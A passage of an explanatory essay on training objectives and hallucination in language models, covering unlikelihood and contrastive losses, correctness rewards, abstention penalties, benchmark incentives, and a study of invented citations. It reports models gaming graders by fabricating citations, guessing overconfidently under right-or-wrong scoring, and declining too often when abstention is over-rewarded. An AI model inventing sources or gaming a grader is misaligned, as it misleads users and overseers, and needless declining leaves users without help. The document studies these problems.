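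The text was less repetitive but not more truthful. In one of the improved continuations, a basketball player is named to the All-NBA First Team, which is for professionals, and a month later is a finalist for the Naismith Award, which is for college players.

The same formula could penalise false statements if someone supplied them. Suppose developers attach all 364 wrong dates, as negative candidates, to every training sentence about a birthday. For a person whose date the model can't learn, the extra term is almost exactly α times the probability of giving any date. If writers abstain 2% of the time, these are the abstention rates that minimise the expected loss:

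| α | Abstains about Ines Varga | Abstains about Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss only) | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 14% | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 2% |

The model has learned Einstein's birthday and gives the wrong dates almost no probability, so the penalty doesn't affect it. Unlike under log loss, whether the model abstains therefore depends on what it knows. However, the developers must already know every birthday. A shorter list of wrong dates would hardly help, because a single date with a probability of 1/365 adds only 0.003 nats to the penalty when α is 1. A wrong answer given 90% probability adds 2.3 nats, so the method suits confident errors, such as popular myths, better than scattered guesses.

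### Contradictions in conversation

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the unlikelihood penalty to contradictions. They used pairs of sentences from chats, labelled by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They trained their model with log loss on the consistent pairs and with the penalty on every token of the contradicting sentences.

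| | Log loss | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a sentence that follows over a contradiction | 72% | 96% |
| Prefers an unrelated sentence over a contradiction | 18% | 78% |
| Perplexity on contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Perplexity on ordinary chats | 11.4 | 11.9 |

The model trained with log loss often gave contradictions a higher probability than the alternatives, probably because contradictions reuse the words of the sentence they contradict. After a speaker said that they did not like running, it rated "I love running" as more likely than "I despise running". Training with the penalty reversed this order. The gains were smaller in a more realistic test that used whole conversations, where the model trained with the penalty gave an unrelated sentence a higher probability than a contradiction 70% of the time, up from 37% without it.

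In one example that comes close to a factual error, a speaker has worked in real estate for 12 years. The log-loss model slightly preferred a reply that said 15, while the penalised model strongly preferred 12. It could do this because the right number was already in the conversation. The test measures consistency with what a speaker has said, so it would not catch a speaker who always gives the same false birthday.

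### Contrastive token losses

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, sorted the vocabulary into three groups at each position: the token that occurred, the negative tokens that the model should avoid, and the irrelevant tokens, which are all the others. Their loss compares only the first two groups:

contrastive loss = log(1 + Σ exp(z_n − z))

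Here z is the score of the token that occurred, and the sum runs over the negative tokens n. If it ran over the rest of the vocabulary instead, this would be the ordinary log loss. Jiang and colleagues train with the two losses added together.

The earlier sentence about Marie Curie, in which the model gave "Warsaw" 0.5 and "Poland" and "Paris" 0.2 each, shows the difference. If the text says "Warsaw" and someone has marked "Paris" as negative, the gradients on the scores are:

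| Token | Log loss | With unlikelihood (α = 1) | With the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | −0.50 | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Poland | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Paris | +0.20 | +0.40 | +0.49 |

Log loss pushes "Poland" and "Paris" down equally, while unlikelihood training and the contrastive loss both push the false "Paris" down more. Unlikelihood training also pushes up every token not marked as false, which Jiang and colleagues consider a flaw because it can raise irrelevant tokens. The contrastive loss does not push those tokens up or down.

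In their experiments, though, the negative tokens were just the previous 60 tokens of the text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia and measured repetition. With greedy decoding, 50.9% of four-token sequences were repeats after log-loss training, 14.4% after unlikelihood training and 0.8% after contrastive training, compared with 1.1% in human text. Perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.7 on long passages, but from 26 to 64 on passages of 50 tokens.

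The less repetitive text still contained absurd claims. When the contrastive model continued the biography of a man who married around 752, it wrote that Henry VIII approved a construction project in 758, more than 700 years before the king was born. Jiang and colleagues rightly present this continuation as an improvement over the repetitive alternative.

None of these three studies measured factual errors. Welleck and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested repetition and general text quality, and Li and colleagues also tested contradictions within a conversation. The formulas would work equally well with false statements as the negative examples, but someone would have to identify those statements.

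### Rewards for whole answers

A *sequence-level objective* scores a complete output instead of each token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer y, a grader gives it a reward R(y), and training raises the expected reward:

expected reward = Σ Q(y) R(y)

The model trains on answers it generates itself. Each update makes an answer more likely if its reward was above the model's average and less likely if it was below. One wrong date can make the whole answer lose its reward, however good the rest of the answer is.

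Suppose a correct answer earns one point and any other response earns nothing. A guess at Ines Varga's birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the best strategy is to guess. The push towards guessing equals the probability of abstaining times the difference between the average reward and the reward for abstaining. If a model abstains half the time and 40% of its answers are right, its average reward is 0.2 and the push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. At the same abstention rate, the push on Ines Varga's birthday is only about 0.0007. But networks carry what they learn from one question to similar ones, so a model that learns to attempt questions it can partly answer will probably attempt questions like the birthday one too.

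This reward is also a poor way to teach new facts, because the model has to guess the right date before it gets any reward. Averaged over its answers, the push on the right date's score is p(1 − p), or 0.003 when p is 1/365. When the model trains on a text that contains the date, the push from the log loss is 0.997. Rewarding correctness mostly makes a model more consistent in giving right answers that it already gives some of the time.

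Deducting L points for a wrong answer makes abstaining worthwhile when the model is unsure. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% likely. Giving 75% credit for abstaining, with no penalty for wrong answers, sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3. When a model knows nothing about a birthday, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice.

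Too much credit for abstaining causes a different failure. If declining earns 0.75, a model that is right on half the questions but can't tell which half averages 0.5 by always answering, so it does better by always declining. *PretrainRL* similarly objects that models taught to say "I don't know" can become lazy and decline too much. The reward works well only if the model can tell what it knows.

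### Changing the reward inside the log loss

After rewriting the log loss as a reward scheme, Wu and colleagues tried changing the rewards. Instead of one divided by its probability p, the token that occurred earns

(1/p) raised to the power (1 − p)^β

so that β = 0 gives the log loss. With β = −0.25, a token with a probability of 50% earns 2.28 instead of 2, which makes the model more confident. The other change subtracts 0.1 for any wrong token outside the model's 100 most likely ones.

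Models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, reached about the same perplexity whatever the reward. When trained on another 100 billion tokens, the models with β = −0.25 did consistently better than the log-loss models on knowledge and reasoning. They also generally did better in subsequent reinforcement learning on mathematics. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, however, recall on the TriviaQA questions after 500 billion tokens was between 16.0% and 16.5% for all three values of β, with no advantage for the more confident setting.

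These rewards depend on a token's rank and probability, not on whether it makes a sentence true. For an unknown birthday, β = −0.25 raises the reward for the date in the text only from 365 to about 366. The penalty does not apply to whichever hundred dates the model ranks highest. Wu and colleagues did not test hallucination.

### Penalising wrong answers during pretraining

*PretrainRL* adds information about truth to pretraining to stop common facts from crowding out rare ones. If a corpus contains a thousand times more statements that brand A's shoes are red than that brand B's are blue, a model may learn to write "red" after any mention of shoes.

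The right answers come from databases of facts. To find wrong answers, a program asks the model questions of each type and collects the 20 answers it gives most often. Training then pairs each right answer w with five wrong answers l from this list and minimises

−log σ(β [log(Q(w)/Q₀(w)) − log(Q(l)/Q₀(l))]) + λ × log loss

Q₀ is the model before this training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first part is direct preference optimisation, a method usually used in post-training. The log loss keeps the model's language intact and raises the probability of the right answer.

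Both parts are necessary because the preference part responds only to relative changes. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one has 10%, cutting the wrong one to 0.1% improves the preference loss exactly as much as raising the right one to 10%. The freed probability can then go to another wrong answer. The ablations show the effect. These are accuracies on PopQA, a set of questions that are mostly about little-known subjects:

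| Model | Before | Preference part only | Log loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Training with the preference part alone also narrowed what the models could produce. For Qwen3-4B, the right answer was among the 50 best candidates for 31.6% of questions before training, 18.1% after training with the preference part alone, and 66.4% after training with both.

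The training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so most of the gain probably reflects how well the models stored the facts they were given. It is weak evidence of how they would handle birthdays outside the databases. Training also lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 5.7 points on a set of reasoning tasks and by 2.7 on school mathematics, although its MMLU score hardly changed. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning did far more damage, cutting the MMLU score from 52.4% to 31.8%.

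*PretrainRL* argues that teaching a model to say "I don't know" only conceals its hallucinations. But the best 4-billion-parameter model still failed on more than 60% of PopQA questions, and an abstention on those questions serves users better than a false answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers use benchmark scores to choose their training data, network designs and methods, so a benchmark can influence a model much as a reward does. Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

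Kalai and colleagues argue that separate tests for hallucination don't remove the incentive to guess, because the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Better models won't remove the incentive either. In OpenAI's article on the research, they say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

They propose the *open rubric*, in which each question includes its scoring rule. One version gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and tells the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Another gives credit only for correct answers and tells the model to make its best guess.

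The proposal was tested on four models and 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. The table shows each result before and after adding this method. The shares of right and wrong answers come from the ordinary test, which doesn't mention scoring. The wrong shares are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

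| Model | Right | Wrong | Score when told that errors cost nothing | Score when told that errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

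On the ordinary test, the method removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude, but it lowered accuracy every time, so a developer who cares about the accuracy score would reject it. With open rubrics, the method raised the score of every model under every penalty.

Part of that result follows from the design. When errors carry no penalty, the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the method with one that picks the better of the two answers. They could do this only because the question included the scoring rule, which is why they argue for including it.

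Stating the penalty helped even without the method. With a one-point penalty for each error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 on its ordinary answers but 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. These models could already hold back some of their guesses, but the ordinary test did not reward it. They were still overconfident, because with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method and would have done better to decline every question.

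The experiment changed the prompts, not the training, so it doesn't show how a model would behave after training on such rewards. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model that abstains only when a test mentions a penalty would still invent a date when a user simply asks for someone's birthday.

### Invented citations

A reward can directly teach a model to invent answers if the grader can't tell them from real ones. A made-up reference, for example, looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examined whether this is why chatbots invent references, and registered the hypotheses and analysis before running any model.

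The study used twelve checkpoints, four from each of three open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The four were the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after direct preference optimisation, and the final release. All twelve answered 900 questions about US case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none.

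On the questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions, after post-training. Part of the rise came from models citing sources more often. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, against 76% for the final version.

Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times as high after preference optimisation and again after the final stage. Rewards alone don't explain this increase, because supervised fine-tuning uses log loss on example answers and no reward. Those answers cite sources that the model may never have read about, so it may learn to supply citations whether it knows any or not, just as a base model learns to supply dates.

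When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for at least two citations, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34% to 74%. The share was 45% with a prompt that asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources, so length explains only part of the increase. Under the registered scoring procedure, which missed some invented citations, the share rose from 32% to 57%. The same request reduced invention in the three original base models, mostly because they rarely complied. But in Qwen2.5-72B, a base model Naboulsi added later, the share rose from 48% to 72%.

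Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabricated citations most on questions with obscure sources, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, but it did not. Another experiment trained a simple judge on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. The judge preferred the final OLMo 2 model's answers to the base model's 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. This shows that a careless grader would reward extra citations, but it does not show that the developers' graders were careless. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but "not proven", since models that simply follow instructions would produce the same results. A proper test would have to change the reward during training.

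### The cost in calibration and diversity

The theorem on base models implies that an assistant must be poorly calibrated if it declines whenever it doesn't know an answer, and Kalai and colleagues accept this.

A more practical drawback is that repeated sampling no longer shows how sure a model is. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model that is 60% sure of a date and one that is 95% sure both do best by giving that date every time. The model could still say "I would guess 14 May", but a test that scores responses only as right, wrong or abstaining gives it no credit for the qualification. Kalai and colleagues want future tests to address this limitation.

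Rewarding correctness also does not encourage varied answers. If a user asks for a song on a certain album, every track earns the same reward, so a model that always names the same one loses nothing. A model trained with log loss would learn to name each track with probability proportional to how often people mention it.

### Where the labels come from

Each of these objectives is limited by the accuracy of its labels. Labels for repetition can be computed from the text itself, but labels for facts need a database or a person, and either can be wrong. Suppose human graders decide which answers are right, and 80% of them believe a popular myth. An answer that repeats the myth then gets 0.8 points on average and a true answer gets 0.2, so a model maximises its score by repeating the myth every time. A model that perfectly predicted text by the same people would still state the truth 20% of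 the time.

Automatic checks also make errors. Naboulsi looked up every citation in up to five databases, but the results agreed with human judgement on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, mainly because the databases are incomplete. A language model with web access then had to correct the results. If a developer used the database check alone as a reward, it would penalise a model for citing real but poorly indexed work, and the model could earn more reward by citing only famous papers.

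However, labels don't have to cover every fact if a model can learn from some of them when to hold back. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model to separate its real citations from its invented ones. On citations from questions it had not seen, the classifier scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. At least in this model, then, the activations contain information about whether a citation is probably invented, but a developer may need labelled examples of the same kind of claim to use it. Labels for a few thousand people's birthdays might similarly teach a model to decline when someone asks for Ines Varga's, even if nobody has recorded hers.
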